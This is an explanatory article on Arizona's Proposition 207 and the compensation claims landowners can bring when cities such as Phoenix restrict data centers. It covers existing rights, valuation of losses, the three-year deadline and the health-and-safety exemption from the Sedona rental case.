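# Arizona's Proposition 207 and the cost of restricting data centers

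## What Proposition 207 is and why it matters for data centers

Proposition 207, the Private Property Rights Protection Act, is an Arizona law that lets landowners demand money from the government when a new land use rule lowers the value of their property. Voters passed it in 2006, long before data centers, the large buildings that house computer servers, became a political issue in the state. Many officials now want fewer data centers or tighter limits on where they go. In November 2026, Democrats won the governor's office and both chambers of the legislature together for the first time in 60 years, and party leaders said they would consider a statewide pause in January, as Boan reported in *Arizona Democrats Call For Data Center Moratorium In 2027* (2026). The public may have to pay for such restrictions. Phoenix tightened its own rules in 2025, and eleven landowners have since sought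 compensation or exemptions, claiming nearly $753 million in total. Any payments would come from the city's general fund, according to AZBEX, an Arizona construction trade publication.

(Arizona reuses its proposition numbers. The 2020 measure on legalizing cannabis was also Proposition 207, and has nothing to do with this one.)

### How zoning works

Zoning is the set of local rules about what an owner may build where. A city divides its land into districts for houses, shops, light industry and so on, and an ordinance lists the uses allowed in each. If the list for an industrial district includes warehouses, a warehouse is a by-right use there, and a landowner can build one without a discretionary vote. The owner still needs site plan approval, in which the city checks the drawings against existing standards, such as how far the building sits from the street, where trucks enter and how the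 lot drains. Reviewers can require corrections, but they generally can't reject the project because the neighbors dislike warehouses.

Some other uses require a special permit under the ordinance. This usually means a public hearing, after which the permit may be denied or granted with conditions about noise or landscaping. If the district doesn't allow the use at all, the owner has to ask for a rezoning, which changes the uses allowed on the parcel, and the elected council or board may refuse. If it approves the rezoning, opponents can petition to put the decision on the ballot. In Marana, a town near Tucson, opponents of a data center turned in 2,800 signatures against each of two rezonings in early February 2026, according to Axios' *Marana data center campaign could be sign of things to come* (2026).

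Under Proposition 207, it matters a great deal whether an owner could already build a data center by right or needed a rezoning first. An owner loses an existing right when the city removes data centers from the list of permitted uses, whereas a refused rezoning leaves the owner's rights unchanged. Phoenix is harder to classify because it had no rules specific to data centers until 2025. The owners now claiming money say that data centers had been a permitted use on their land, and that the new ordinance pushes them into a costly rezoning they may not win. Phoenix exempted, or "grandfathered", projects that already had site plan approval. The exemption did not help owners without that approval who had planned to build a data center or sell to someone who would.

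Arizona leaves zoning to its cities and counties instead of using a single statewide code. *Arizona zoning and land use for AI data centers*, from the anonymous Compute Law Blog, explains that one state statute (A.R.S. 9-462.01) gives cities the power to zone and another (A.R.S. 11-811) gives counties that power over land outside any city or town. A county board therefore can't stop a data center in Phoenix, and the Phoenix council can't zone land outside the city. Because cities and counties get their zoning power from state law, the legislature could try to halt data center approvals everywhere in Arizona with one statute.

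Other state officials have narrower powers. On August 31, 2026, Attorney General Kris Mayes called for a moratorium, which nobody else in statewide elected office had yet done, the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported. She could not order one herself, so she urged lawmakers and Governor Katie Hobbs to pass one. She can go to court, and she told Boan that she plans to be "very aggressive" with nuisance and antitrust law. The Arizona Corporation Commission, whose members are also elected statewide, regulates utilities and their rates but does not zone land. Proposition 207 applies at every level of government, so an owner brings a claim against whichever government enacted the rule, including the state.

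### Data centers and the land under them

A data center holds rows of servers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. The industry usually measures its size by the power it can draw, in megawatts, rather than by floor space. AI has increased demand because larger, more complex models need more computing, and the newer machines also draw far more power. A rack of AI chips now needs about 100 kilowatts, whereas a rack of conventional servers once needed 3 to 10, according to the real estate firm CBRE. MSCI's *Capital Trends* (2026) put US construction starts above 12,000 megawatts in 2025, more than double the year before, excluding data centers that companies build for themselves.

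Phoenix is part of this building boom. In mid-2026 it had 1,069 megawatts of data center capacity, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, with only 12 megawatts still available, according to CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026). It was the fourth largest of the continent's eight primary markets. CBRE's figures cover the wholesale rental market, so they presumably exclude campuses that technology companies own and use themselves, like Google's 185 acres east of Phoenix. Another 1,700 megawatts were under construction, according to Steele's *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (2026), which summarizes figures from the property firm JLL.

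Residents complain mostly about water, power bills and noise. *Attorney General Mayes Calls for Statewide Pause on Data Centers*, a release from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, noted that a data center can use tens or even hundreds of millions of gallons a year for cooling, in a state that had just lost almost 30 percent of its Colorado River supply. Some newer data centers use much less water because they cool with air, but air cooling generally takes more electricity, according to Axios' *Arizona emerges as test case for AI's energy and water crunch*. The opposition crosses party lines. Deseret News (2026) found it in Democratic Tucson, conservative-leaning Marana and the Republican suburb of Chandler.

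The scarcity of power that worries residents also makes land with good access to power expensive. *Where value is created in data center land* (Mauro, 2026), an analysis of 80 land sales for the valuation firm Altus Group, found that the best predictor of price was how much electricity local utilities had committed to data centers. Within a given market, sites less than half a mile from a substation sold for about twice as much per acre as comparable sites two to five miles away. Such sites are hard to find around Phoenix, where the two main utilities, SRP and APS, have restricted how much power they will deliver, according to CBRE's figures for the second half of 2025. Nationally, data center sites accounted for 30 percent of spending on development land in the first quarter of 2026, up from 19 percent a year earlier, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Site Demand Fuels Surging US Land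 Prices*.

Zoning also affects the price of land. Mauro found that experienced buyers strongly prefer by-right sites and avoid rezonings, because a rezoning can take a long time and buyers can't hedge against the delay. A special-permit requirement affects the price too. So a city may be able to lower the value of land just by moving data centers from the by-right list to the special-permit list, even if it never refuses one.

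The extra value of the land is harder to estimate, but two sales in Avondale, just west of Phoenix, give some idea. In 2024 the developer QTS paid $246.8 million for 206 acres of dairy farm for a data center, nearly $1.2 million an acre, according to The Real Deal's *QTS buys site for data center near Phoenix for nearly $250M* (2024). The Phoenix Business Journal's *Developer snags 38-acre Valley site for huge tech park* (2026) reports that another company paid $18.05 million in April 2026 for 38 acres in the same city, where it plans ordinary industrial buildings. That works out to about $475,000 an acre.

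The data center land cost two and a half times as much, but that ratio is unreliable because the sales are two years apart and the parcels differ in size. Both prices are also above Mauro's range for data center land in Phoenix, central Ohio and Atlanta, which is $100,000 to $460,000 an acre. Individual prices can be far from the average. Small parcels next to a substation can sell for millions an acre, and huge tracts of open land for very little. One of the Phoenix claimants, West Buckeye Rd LP, alleges in its lawsuit that the new ordinance cut the value of 70 acres by more than $54 million. That is about $770,000 an acre in lost value alone, well above the top of Mauro's range for the full price. The claim could still be right for that parcel, but a city would have good reason to want its own appraisal.

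### *Kelo* and the 2006 campaign

The 2006 campaign focused less on land use rules than on eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use in exchange for payment. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that a city may use this power to carry out an economic development plan. Many people were angry because they took the ruling to mean that a city could take a family's house and give the land to a developer. Property rights groups in several states drew on that anger to propose ballot measures.

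Beyond responding to *Kelo*, the groups wanted governments to pay landowners when a regulation merely reduced the value of their land. Several states had passed laws to this effect in the 1990s, and Oregon voters had adopted a sweeping version in 2004. Arizona's measure combined this idea with limits on eminent domain. *Land Use Regulation in Arizona After the Private Property Rights Protection Act*, a 2009 law review note by Sparks, found that supporters talked mainly about eminent domain. One supporter warned that without the measure everyone's home was at risk of seizure. The measure's text listed six Arizona cases, all about eminent domain. Mesa, for instance, had tried to take a family's brake shop so that a hardware store could expand, and Chandler had tried to take a fast food restaurant to make room for more upscale ones. The text's complaints about regulation were general and included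 no examples.

Sparks thinks the law is bad, and that opinion shapes the account, but anyone can check the six cases in the measure itself.

On November 7, 2006, Arizonans approved Proposition 207 by 955,533 votes to 519,161, or just under 65 percent. Voters in California, Idaho and Washington rejected similar measures the same year. It is hard to tell how many Arizonans wanted the part about regulation, since they had to accept or reject the whole package. The legislature can't repeal the proposition.

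The eminent domain half of the law narrows the purposes for which a government may take property. It has little bearing on data centers, because a city that restricts them leaves the land with its owner. The Phoenix claims rely on the other half, at A.R.S. 12-1134. When a new land use law cuts back an owner's existing rights and so reduces the property's fair market value, the government that enacted it owes the owner compensation, unless an exemption applies or the government agrees not to enforce the law on that parcel. Any loss in value qualifies, however small. Sparks contrasted this with states that set a minimum loss, which is 20 percent of the property's value in Louisiana, 25 percent in Texas and 40 percent in Mississippi.

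### The federal rule on lost value

Without Proposition 207, most of these owners would have little chance of compensation. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Since *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon* in 1922, the Supreme Court has accepted that a regulation can also be a taking, known as a regulatory taking, if it "goes too far". That standard is hard to meet. The owner in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) had a strong case because a state law barred any habitable building on his lots, which a lower court found had made them worthless.

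If the owner keeps some valuable use of the land, courts weigh the economic loss against the kind of regulation, the public policy behind it and the facts of the case. Owners usually lose, on the reasoning that nearly every land rule causes someone a loss and a government that had to pay each time could hardly regulate. Sparks notes that before 2006, Arizona courts also applied this federal approach to claims under state law.

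At the two Avondale prices, $1.2 million an acre for a data center site and $475,000 an acre for warehouses, the owner of 100 acres would lose $72.5 million, about 60 percent of the land's value, if a city banned data centers but still allowed warehouses. The owner would still have warehouse land worth $47.5 million. A federal takings claim would probably fail on those facts. But under Proposition 207, if the owner had the right to build a data center before the ban and no exemption applied, the city would have to pay the owner the full $72.5 million or let the data center go ahead.

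## What an owner must show to be paid

Whether the owner of those 100 acres could collect $72.5 million would depend on A.R.S. 12-1134, the Arizona Legislature's *Diminution in value; just compensation*, which has four elements. The owner must have held an existing right to use, divide, sell or possess the land, and a land use law must have reduced that right. The government must have enacted the law after the owner acquired the property, and the law must have lowered the property's fair market value. Even then, the government can avoid paying by proving that its law falls under an exemption, such as the one for public health and safety.

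### Who can claim, and against what

A drop in property value doesn't by itself entitle an owner to payment. Webb (2026), in *Homeowners accuse Phoenix of "backroom deals" in $11 million data center claim*, reported that a residents' group in Ahwatukee, part of Phoenix, wants $11 million from the city over a 38-acre data center project. The group complains of noise, lost property value and permits that it says the city rushed. The project may well have lowered the value of nearby houses, but the homeowners can still use, divide and sell their own property as before, so they would have to base their claim on a law other than Proposition 207.

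Under the Arizona Legislature's *Definitions* (A.R.S. 12-1136), a land use law includes any statute, rule, ordinance or resolution that regulates the use or division of land, so state agency rules can lead to claims too. In May 2026 the developer Buckeye Tartesso (2026) and related companies demanded compensation over state water rules that had stalled a planned community. In a letter that closely follows the statute, they wrote that they acquired the land before the rules, that the rules kept them from getting the water certificates they needed to subdivide it and sell lots, and that the land had lost much of its value. An owner of data center land would make the same points about a zoning ordinance.

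A change in staff practice is harder to challenge. If Phoenix planners had stopped accepting data centers without a new ordinance, an owner might have struggled to identify an "enacted" law.

The law only has to reduce the owner's right, not ban the use. The data center rules Phoenix adopted in July 2025 did this by taking away a by-right use, though the city's planning director, Josh Bednarek, correctly said in its announcement that Phoenix was "not banning data centers".

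The owner must also have acquired the land before the rules came in. Someone who bought land in Phoenix in August 2025 can't claim compensation for rules from July 2025, presumably because the buyer knew or should have known about the rules and could have paid less. An owner who moved land from one of their companies to another after the rules came in might have the same problem, since the second company would have acquired it too late.

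Finally, only the holder of fee title, meaning full legal ownership, counts as an owner. A developer with an option to buy a farm doesn't qualify, even if the developer has done all the planning, and neither does a tenant. In May 2025, representatives of American Express warned Phoenix planners in an email that the draft rules would not permit the second phase of its data center campus. Because the company leases that land from the state, it would have had no claim under Proposition 207 for the lost expansion. The state probably wouldn't have had one either, because the Act protects private property.

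### From demand to lawsuit

A claim starts with a written demand for a specific sum, so most owners will want an appraisal first. The government then has 90 days to agree with the owner on a payment, amend or repeal the law, or issue a binding waiver, which is a promise not to enforce the law on that one parcel. If it does none of these and the law still applies to the parcel after 90 days, the owner can sue in the county where the land is.

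The two sides can keep negotiating after the 90 days, and often do. Phoenix has been working out deals with owners, including the developer Aligned Data Centers, according to ABC15's *Phoenix negotiates with developers after data center zoning rules trigger claims*. Marana was considering a deal in early December 2026, according to AZPM's *Marana considers agreement with developer over $350 million data center claim* (2026).

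A government that grants a waiver pays nothing but permanently gives up the rule on that parcel. The City of Phoenix (2026) council agenda for January 21 included a request to authorize a binding waiver for a property called the Sheely Center, limited to the special permit provisions for data centers. The council had postponed the item three times. One resident called it "concerning" to see yet another waiver.

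Under the Act a waiver "runs with the land", so it passes to whoever buys the parcel. This makes it valuable to a family that only wants to sell its land to a company planning a data center. Under the same subsection a demand also runs with the land, so it appears that a buyer can take over a demand the seller has already made, even if the buyer acquired the land too late to start one.

Under Arizona's Act, an owner can demand money without first applying "to remove, modify, vary or otherwise alter" the way the law applies to the property. In a federal takings case, by contrast, the owner usually needs a final decision from the city on what it will allow before a court will hear the claim. A city could argue that a special permit is different, because an owner who applies for one is following the new law, not asking for relief from it. But that reading would let a city delay nearly any claim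 by adding a permit process, which seems to be what the voters' text was meant to prevent.

The rules on legal fees also favor owners. Under A.R.S. 12-1135, *Attorney fees and costs*, an owner who loses never has to pay the government's lawyers. An owner who wins "may" recover fees, so the judge decides. (In eminent domain cases, the owner "shall" recover them if the court finds that a taking was not for a public use.) The cost of losing a $50 million claim is small next to the possible gain. But an owner who has lost $20,000 could spend more on lawyers than the award is worth, and the judge might not order the city to cover the bill.

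The Act adds to an owner's other remedies and replaces none of them, so an owner can bring a federal takings claim in addition.

### The three-year limit

An owner has three years to act, and one Flagstaff landowner, Paul Turner, lost a case by getting the dates wrong. He wanted to build a retirement home in the city, but on June 19, 2007, Flagstaff adopted an ordinance that strictly limited building in its historic district, and he could no longer build the house as planned. Turner demanded compensation the next day. The city didn't answer, and he sued in October.

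Turner was the only shareholder of Aspen 528, the company that held title to the land. In 2011 the Arizona Court of Appeals held that the company was the owner, so his demand letter didn't count. Aspen had sent its own demand on May 18, 2010, about a month before the three years ran out. It waited for the city to respond, as the Act requires, and sued on September 15, when the ordinance was three years and almost three months old.

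Aspen argued that the 90-day wait should not count toward the three-year deadline, since it could not sue until the wait was over. Without those 90 days, it would have met the deadline by two days. Judge Thompson rejected the argument in *Aspen 528, LLC v. City of Flagstaff, Arizona* (2012). Thompson compared Proposition 207 with Arizona's general one-year limit for suing a public body, which starts when the claim "accrues", meaning when the person can first sue. Proposition 207 does not use that wording. Its three years start when the land use law takes effect, or when the reduction first applies to the owner's parcel, if that is later.

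Aspen also got no help from an Arizona statute that sometimes gives the right plaintiff extra time after a suit by the wrong one fails. Both sides had agreed to dismiss Turner's suit, and the court treated this as a voluntary dismissal. Aspen therefore needed a judge's permission to file late, which it had not requested.

The ruling took three months away from owners, as the Goldwater Institute's *Courts should stop cities from evading property rights laws* (2014) complained. The institute, a Phoenix group that campaigns and litigates for property rights, asked the state Supreme Court to take the case. In 2018 state senators considered a bill that would have paused the time limit for up to 90 days while the government reviewed a demand. The Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for S.B. 1252* noted that the bill needed the votes of three-fourths of the members of each chamber. That requirement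 comes from the Voter Protection Act, a 1998 ballot measure that limits the legislature's power to change laws approved by voters. Section 12-1134 still contains no such pause.

The Flagstaff decision isn't binding precedent, and another court could read the statute differently. But its reading fits the words of the Act well, and an owner with millions at stake would be foolish to count on a different one. The safe course is to send the demand more than 90 days before the three years end.

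An owner affected by a data center rule that took effect in December 2024 would have to sue by December 2027, and so would need to send a demand by about September 2027. Phoenix adopted its rules on July 2, 2025, according to ABC15's *Phoenix adopts data center regulations, sets noise limits and zoning requirements*. Counting from that date, an owner could sue until July 2, 2028, and could safely send a demand until around the start of April 2028. City ordinances in Arizona generally take effect 30 days after adoption, which could add a month, but a careful owner wouldn't rely on the extra time. Phoenix could keep receiving new demands for more than a year, beyond the eleven it already has.

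Some owners may have longer to sue, because the three years can start when the reduction first applies to their parcel. Menlo Equities, a property company, had preliminary site plan approval for a data center campus in Phoenix that was due to expire on May 10, 2026. If the approval protected the project from the new rules only until that day, the company could argue that it has until May 2029 to sue. Land that a city annexes after adopting its rules might raise the same issue.

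### An existing right, or only tolerance?

Phoenix owners may find the existing right the hardest element to prove, because the old zoning ordinance neither listed data centers as a permitted use nor prohibited them. Planners had allowed them in commercial and commerce park districts "through informal interpretations" of the ordinance, according to a report to the council by deputy city manager Alan Stephenson, quoted in Maryniak (2024), *Jordan Rose, founder and president of Rose Law Group, says Phoenix's efforts*. The City of Phoenix's *Staff Report Zoning Ordinance Text Amendment Z-TA-2-25-Y* (2025) gave the same account the following May.

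The law firm Snell & Wilmer explained the interpretation in a letter to the city on behalf of Menlo Equities. Phoenix's ordinance did define "telecom hotels", buildings where telephone and internet companies house their equipment. The zoning administrator, who has authority to interpret the ordinance, decided that a data center was a similar use. Telecom hotels were allowed by right in the neighborhood retail district. Because the ordinance is cumulative, more intensive districts also allow what less intensive ones allow, so an owner could build a data center by right in a commerce park too. The firm cited a letter from the city dated December 15, 2021, as an example of this interpretation.

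Owners argue that the zoning administrator's decision on data centers gave them a right like any other. No ordinance can name every possible use, so cities give someone the power to decide where an unlisted use belongs. Once the administrator had decided, owners could get data centers approved without a council vote, and they bought and planned accordingly. Google told the city that the draft rules would require a special permit in every district where data centers were "presently permitted by right". Jordan Rose, a lawyer for several developers, warned planners in April 2025 that changing the rules partway through a project would in effect downzone the land and trigger payments under Proposition 207.

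One owner's history shows how much some of them had relied on the city's position. Dairy 51.8, which owns 66 acres beside a freeway in the southwest of the city, described it in a letter of May 27, 2025. According to its lawyer, Cameron Artigue, a city official had confirmed in the 2021 letter that data centers were a permitted use in commerce parks. The city had also listed them among the uses it wanted in that area, in a public presentation in 2020. The owner had since applied to the utility SRP for power and made payments toward a study of the load. It expected to pay a share of grid upgrades that could exceed $100 million. (Artigue knew the other side of such disputes, having represented Flagstaff against Aspen 528.)

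Artigue asserted a "vested" right, which is more than Proposition 207 requires. An owner has a vested right when a project has gone so far in reliance on the old rules that the government can no longer apply new ones to it. Proposition 207 requires only an existing right, which an owner can have without spending money or drawing up plans. A dairy farmer who has never spoken to a utility could have an existing right to build a data center. Money spent is still useful evidence, because it shows that people in the market believed the right was real.

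The city can answer that its planners were merely tolerating a use the council had never approved. Only the council can amend the zoning ordinance, and an official can change their mind after writing an informal letter. Snell & Wilmer's own letter says that the administrator allowed data centers because they were like offices. When Phoenix adopted the new rules, it said that older data centers were about the size of an office or a telecom building, whereas newer ones are large industrial facilities with high-voltage equipment. The city can therefore argue that the administrator's opinion gave nobody a right to build the newer kind. Its announcement also described the 2025 ordinance as adding data centers as a permitted use, which would make little sense if they were already permitted.

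The argument about size is less convincing because Phoenix did not apply it consistently. In May 2024, under the old interpretation, the city gave preliminary approval to Menlo's plan for five buildings, mainly for data centers. They would have more than a million square feet of space, far more than a typical office block. The wording of an announcement written after the dispute began is also weak evidence of what the ordinance meant before.

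Owners would have much less to argue if a city's code expressly forbade the use. Sedona's code, for example, had prohibited short-term rentals of homes since 1995, according to *Sedona Grand, LLC v. City of Sedona* (2012), the law firm Osborn Maledon's summary of a case about a later ordinance. Phoenix's code did not expressly prohibit data centers, and city officials told people in writing that they could build them.

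No court appears to have decided whether an informal interpretation creates an existing right under the Act. The owners seem to have the better argument in the districts the 2021 letter covered, and a weaker one where they must extend the letter's reasoning to another district or a very different kind of building. Phoenix's willingness to negotiate suggests it takes the claims seriously, although cities also settle weak claims when the sums are large. If the city settles or waives all of them, courts may not decide the question for years.

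### How much the owner has lost

An owner who proves the right must also prove the loss in value. The Act defines fair market value as the most likely price the land would bring on the open market, given reasonable time to find a buyer who knows "all the uses and purposes to which it is adapted". A cotton field next to a substation is therefore worth what a data center company would pay for it, even if the owner has only ever grown cotton. Just compensation is the fall in that value caused by the law, as of the date of enactment. Later rises or falls in the price of data center land don't change the amount the government owes.

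An appraiser has to estimate what the land would have sold for on July 2, 2025, the day the Phoenix council enacted its data center rules, if no new rules had been coming. Comparing sales from the week before with sales from the week after isn't enough, because buyers who followed the news would have cut their offers well before the vote. In December 2024 the council told staff to start work on the rules, and planners published a draft on May 1, 2025.

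Suppose a parcel is worth $40 million if the owner may build a data center and $25 million if not. A ban costs the owner the difference, $15 million. Now suppose the city instead requires a rezoning, that the owner has an even chance of getting it, and that applying costs $1 million. The land is then worth $32.5 million on average, or $31.5 million after the cost of applying, so the owner has lost $8.5 million.

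The chance of approval makes a large difference:

| What the city requires | Value of the land | Owner's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No rezoning (by-right use) | $40 million | None |
| Rezoning, 80 percent chance | $36 million | $4 million |
| Rezoning, 50 percent chance | $31.5 million | $8.5 million |
| Rezoning, 20 percent chance | $27 million | $13 million |
| Ban | $25 million | $15 million |

Every ten percentage points in the chance of getting a permit are worth $1.5 million, and nobody can observe the true chance. When Phoenix adopted its special permit requirement, it had no record of granting or refusing such permits for data centers. Each side's appraiser would have to rely on how the council had treated other unpopular projects, how near the houses were and what council members had said in public. Since the Act doesn't make the owner apply first, a court could decide the case without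 anyone finding out what the council would have done.

To keep the loss small, the city's lawyers would have to argue that the council would probably approve the data center, even though council members may have been telling residents that the new rules let them refuse it. The owner has a similar conflict, because a company that tells a court approval is hopeless will not want its lenders to hear that.

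These sums also include no discount for risk or delay, although Mauro found a preference for by-right sites. If buyers wanted another 10 percent off for the wait and the uncertainty, the land in the 50 percent case would be worth about $28.4 million, and the loss would grow to nearly $11.7 million.

Other adjustments help the city. The $40 million assumes that buyers before the new rules were sure they could build. If they saw a one in five chance that Phoenix would drop its informal interpretation, they would have paid only $37 million, and even a ban would cost the owner $12 million instead of $15 million. Doubt about the existing right can therefore lower the award even when the owner wins on that point. The price also depends on the electricity supply. Murphy wrote in AZBEX that the new rules left the developer Vintage Partners in a "complicated situation" in 2025 over 63 acres in Phoenix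 that already had transmission lines and a substation next door. A site like that can support a high estimate. For land without a firm supply of electricity, the city's appraiser could say that no data center company would have paid $40 million even before the new rules.

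## Which rules are exempt from payment

An owner can prove an existing right and a loss in value and still collect nothing, because A.R.S. 12-1134 contains seven exemptions. Under the Arizona Legislature's official text, the government owes no compensation for a land use law that does any of the following:

1. Protects the public's health and safety. The text gives examples, including building codes, fire codes, sanitation, traffic control, pollution control and rules on waste.
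2. Restricts a use "commonly and historically recognized as a public nuisance under common law", the law that judges built up case by case. A tannery that fills a neighborhood with its stench would probably qualify. Data centers are too new to qualify as a class, though a very loud one might be a nuisance.
3. Carries out a requirement of federal law.
4. Restricts housing for sex offenders, illegal drug sales, liquor, pornography, or nude dancing and other adult businesses, as long as the restriction is constitutional.
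5. Sets the locations of utility facilities, such as power plants. A data center buys electricity and doesn't supply it, so it would not seem to count.
6. Does not directly regulate the owner's land. A rise in water rates, for instance, could make a site less valuable without regulating the land itself.
7. Predates the Act, which took effect on December 7, 2006.

The health and safety exemption matters most for data centers, and it is narrower than the standard cities are used to. Before 2006, Arizona judges upheld zoning that had a substantial relation to "the public health, safety, morals or general welfare". Bolick and Sandefur (2012) pointed out in *Brief Amicus Curiae of Goldwater Institute* that the exemptions leave out "general welfare". A city may still adopt a rule that makes a neighborhood more pleasant or reserves land for employers, but it may have to pay owners whose property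 loses value as a result.

### The Sedona rental case

The main court decision on the exemption is about vacation homes. In 1995, Sedona, a small tourist city, banned rentals of single-family homes for fewer than 30 days. A company called Sedona Grand owned a house there that its website described as suitable for "vacation rental", according to KTAR's *Sedona property rights case before Arizona court*. In 2007 the company began selling options to buy the house, each with the exclusive right to occupy and "inspect" it for a set period. The city had warned in February that the scheme violated the ban, but the company sold eleven options between May and November, all for stays of under 30 days.

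On January 22, 2008, the city council passed a tougher ordinance. Anyone who broke the ban now faced a fine of up to $2,500, jail, or both. The ordinance also broadened the ban to cover rent paid in goods or labor, and options to purchase that let someone stay for less than 30 days. Sedona Grand demanded compensation in February and sued in May.

The trial court agreed that the ordinance was a land use law, but ruled that the council's declaration of a health and safety purpose was enough to exempt it. The court did not decide whether the options were already illegal under the 1995 ban.

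The Arizona Court of Appeals reversed the ruling on the exemption. In *Sedona Grand v. Sedona*, Judge Swann (2012) wrote for a unanimous panel that a city can't avoid payment merely by declaring a purpose. It must establish "by a preponderance of the evidence" (more likely than not) that it enacted the law "for the principal purpose of protecting the public's health and safety".

Swann reasoned that the voters had put the burden of proof on the government, which would mean little if a city could meet it by repeating the words of the exemption. Swann also looked at the eminent domain half of the Act, which requires judges to decide for themselves whether a use of property is public, whatever the legislators assert. Swann did not go quite that far for land use laws, and allowed that a council's declaration has some relevance.

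A city needs no further evidence when the link between a rule and health is "self-evident", as it was in two earlier Arizona cases that Swann discussed. One concerned an ordinance against heaps of garbage, which attract rodents and snakes and can catch fire, and the other concerned building in a floodplain. The danger of a short stay in a house is much less obvious. Sedona's council had mentioned noise, traffic and overcrowding in its statement of purpose, but the statement opened with the city's "small-town character, scenic beauty and natural resources". This suggested to the judges that the council wanted to protect the character of neighborhoods, which they considered "entirely distinct" from public health.

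The city had also argued that the 2008 ordinance merely enforced the 1995 ban, which predated the Act. The panel disagreed, because under the new definitions even a homeowner who let a babysitter or house-sitter stay might be breaking the law. But only the parts of the ordinance that went beyond the old ban could lead to compensation. By the same reasoning, a city that tightened an old limit on industrial noise would risk claims over the difference between the two limits, while the original limit would stay exempt.

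### After the appeal

Sedona asked the state Supreme Court to take the case, with support from the League of Arizona Cities and Towns. Joni Hoffman, the league's attorney, argued that elected officials should decide what health and safety require. The league also argued that councils could not practically go to court to justify each decision, and that the ruling would severely limit them on matters such as water use. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on August 28, 2012.

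The dispute went back to the trial court in Yavapai County, where the city had to produce its evidence. In an October 2014 brief for the owner, the Goldwater Institute argued that the evidence was weak. Most of the residents' complaints were about strangers in the neighborhood or problems that might arise. At a council meeting in July 2007, eleven of the fifteen residents who spoke wanted looser rules. City staff had drafted a narrower ordinance that dealt with parking, business registration and taxes, but the council chose the broad ban.

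The brief also proposed a stricter test, borrowed from federal cases about the conditions that cities attach to building permits. A city would have to show an "essential nexus" between the rule and a health problem, and that the rule was "roughly proportional" to the problem. The test in Swann's opinion depended only on the rule's principal purpose, not on proportionality, so a clumsy rule that the council sincerely adopted for health reasons could still be exempt.

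The trial court eventually ruled for the owner, finding that Sedona was not exempt, according to the Goldwater Institute's *Protecting Property Owners’ Right to Rent Out Their Land*. A trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, so it settles little for other cities.

Later disputes have not made the test much clearer. In 2016 the legislature barred cities from prohibiting short-term rentals. The Arizona Capitol Times reported that the Court of Appeals relied on that legislation when it ruled against Sedona again in November 2025, this time over rentals in a mobile home park. The Goldwater Institute's *Motel Owner's Property Rights Vindicated Thanks to Goldwater* (2025) reports that a motel owner in Holbrook won compensation under Proposition 207 in 2025, after a zoning change by the city caused the motel's sale to fall through. The institute called this a "favorable resolution" and did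 not mention a court ruling on health and safety. A judge with a data center case would probably still start from the 2012 decision.

### Five kinds of data center rule

A noise limit should be the easiest data center rule to defend. Cooling equipment runs day and night, and a city could support the limit with sound measurements taken near existing data centers and medical research on how noise disturbs sleep. Even the Goldwater Institute's brief for Sedona Grand listed the noise codes of Tempe and Glendale among the direct regulations that "would likely absolve" a city of liability. Sedona had also complained of noise, but it banned short-term stays instead of limiting the noise.

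The link to health is weakest when the noise limit is so low that it prevents only annoyance, or when a factory next door is allowed to be louder. A judge might then suspect that the city just didn't want data centers. A specific decibel limit helps the city show the link, because the city can compare the number with the research. Phoenix added decibel thresholds between the first draft and the final version of its restrictions, according to AZBEX's *Phoenix council votes for data center restrictions*.

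A minimum distance from homes is harder to justify. The city would need evidence of how far noise and exhaust from backup generators carry at harmful levels, and it would have to explain why it chose, say, 500 feet and not 300. The rule's main weakness is that it would keep out even a data center that is quiet at its own fence, which a decibel limit would allow. The city could reasonably reply that a fixed distance is simpler to enforce and that machinery gets louder with age, but measurements from older data centers would make this argument more convincing.

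Rules that keep data centers away from things other than homes may have no link to health. The draft that Phoenix published in May 2025 would have kept data centers at least half a mile from high-capacity transit, according to Axios' *Phoenix City Council to consider zoning policy for data centers* (2025). The exemption lists traffic control as an example, but a data center employs few people and so brings little traffic. The city probably proposed the rule because it would rather have homes and offices near its stations.

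To show that a limit on groundwater for cooling protects public health, the government would need records of falling well levels and a forecast that more pumping would endanger the supply of drinking water. A shortage of drinking water is clearly a health matter, but saving water so that the city can keep growing is closer to an economic aim, and the two are often hard to separate. The government's case is weakest where the shortage is decades away, or where farms and golf courses may pump without limit. A single data center might also use too little water to endanger anyone, in which case the government would have to rely on the combined effect of many users.

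An owner would find it harder to argue that a water limit was really aimed at data centers if it covered every large user. Phoenix passed an ordinance on large water users in 2024, a year before its data center rules. In August 2025, the City of Tucson sped up work on its own ordinance for large water users.

A design standard has the weakest link to health. Phoenix's draft called for decorative architecture and landscaping to avoid "large, monolithic buildings", and medical research is unlikely to support such a requirement. In 2006, opponents of Proposition 207 warned voters that "neighborhood preservation codes" and "historic overlay zoning" could lead to payments. Phoenix later faced such a claim after it gave historic status to a single house, roughly a century old, that the owner wanted to demolish. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Under Advisement Ruling* (2022) lists the city's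 five defenses, and none was health and safety. One defense, which the city withdrew, was that the ordinance preserved a building and did not directly regulate land.

A city may owe an owner nothing for imposing a design standard. If a more attractive facade adds 1 percent to the cost of a building, the owner may struggle to prove that the land lost any value. Some rules that look like design standards, such as requiring wide lanes for fire engines, also belong to the fire code.

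A ban on all large data centers could cost the city far more. To win the exemption, the city would have to prove that it passed the ban mainly to protect the public from danger. Its best evidence might be a warning from the local utility that more large loads would cause blackouts in summer, when people in Phoenix depend on air conditioning to stay alive. The city's case would be weaker because the ban would also cover air-cooled data centers that are miles from any home and have a secure supply of power. If the city still allowed factories that used just as much electricity, an owner would argue that data centers were no more dangerous.

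The Sedona test is about purpose, so a ban doesn't fail merely because it is broader than necessary. But judges can infer a council's purpose from what its law does, and an unnecessarily broad ban suggests that the council had other reasons. Tucson seems to have recognized this risk. It adopted strict zoning but not a citywide ban for fear of Proposition 207, according to AZBEX's *Tucson council approves major data center restrictions*.

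### How Phoenix describes its rules

Phoenix seems to have written its July 2, 2025 announcement with the exemption in mind. The phrase "health and safety" appears eight times, including in the headline. The city cited power grid reliability, fire risk, access for emergency crews, and noise. Mayor Kate Gallego said that data centers had grown tenfold over more than 30 years and that regulations to protect the public had to grow too.

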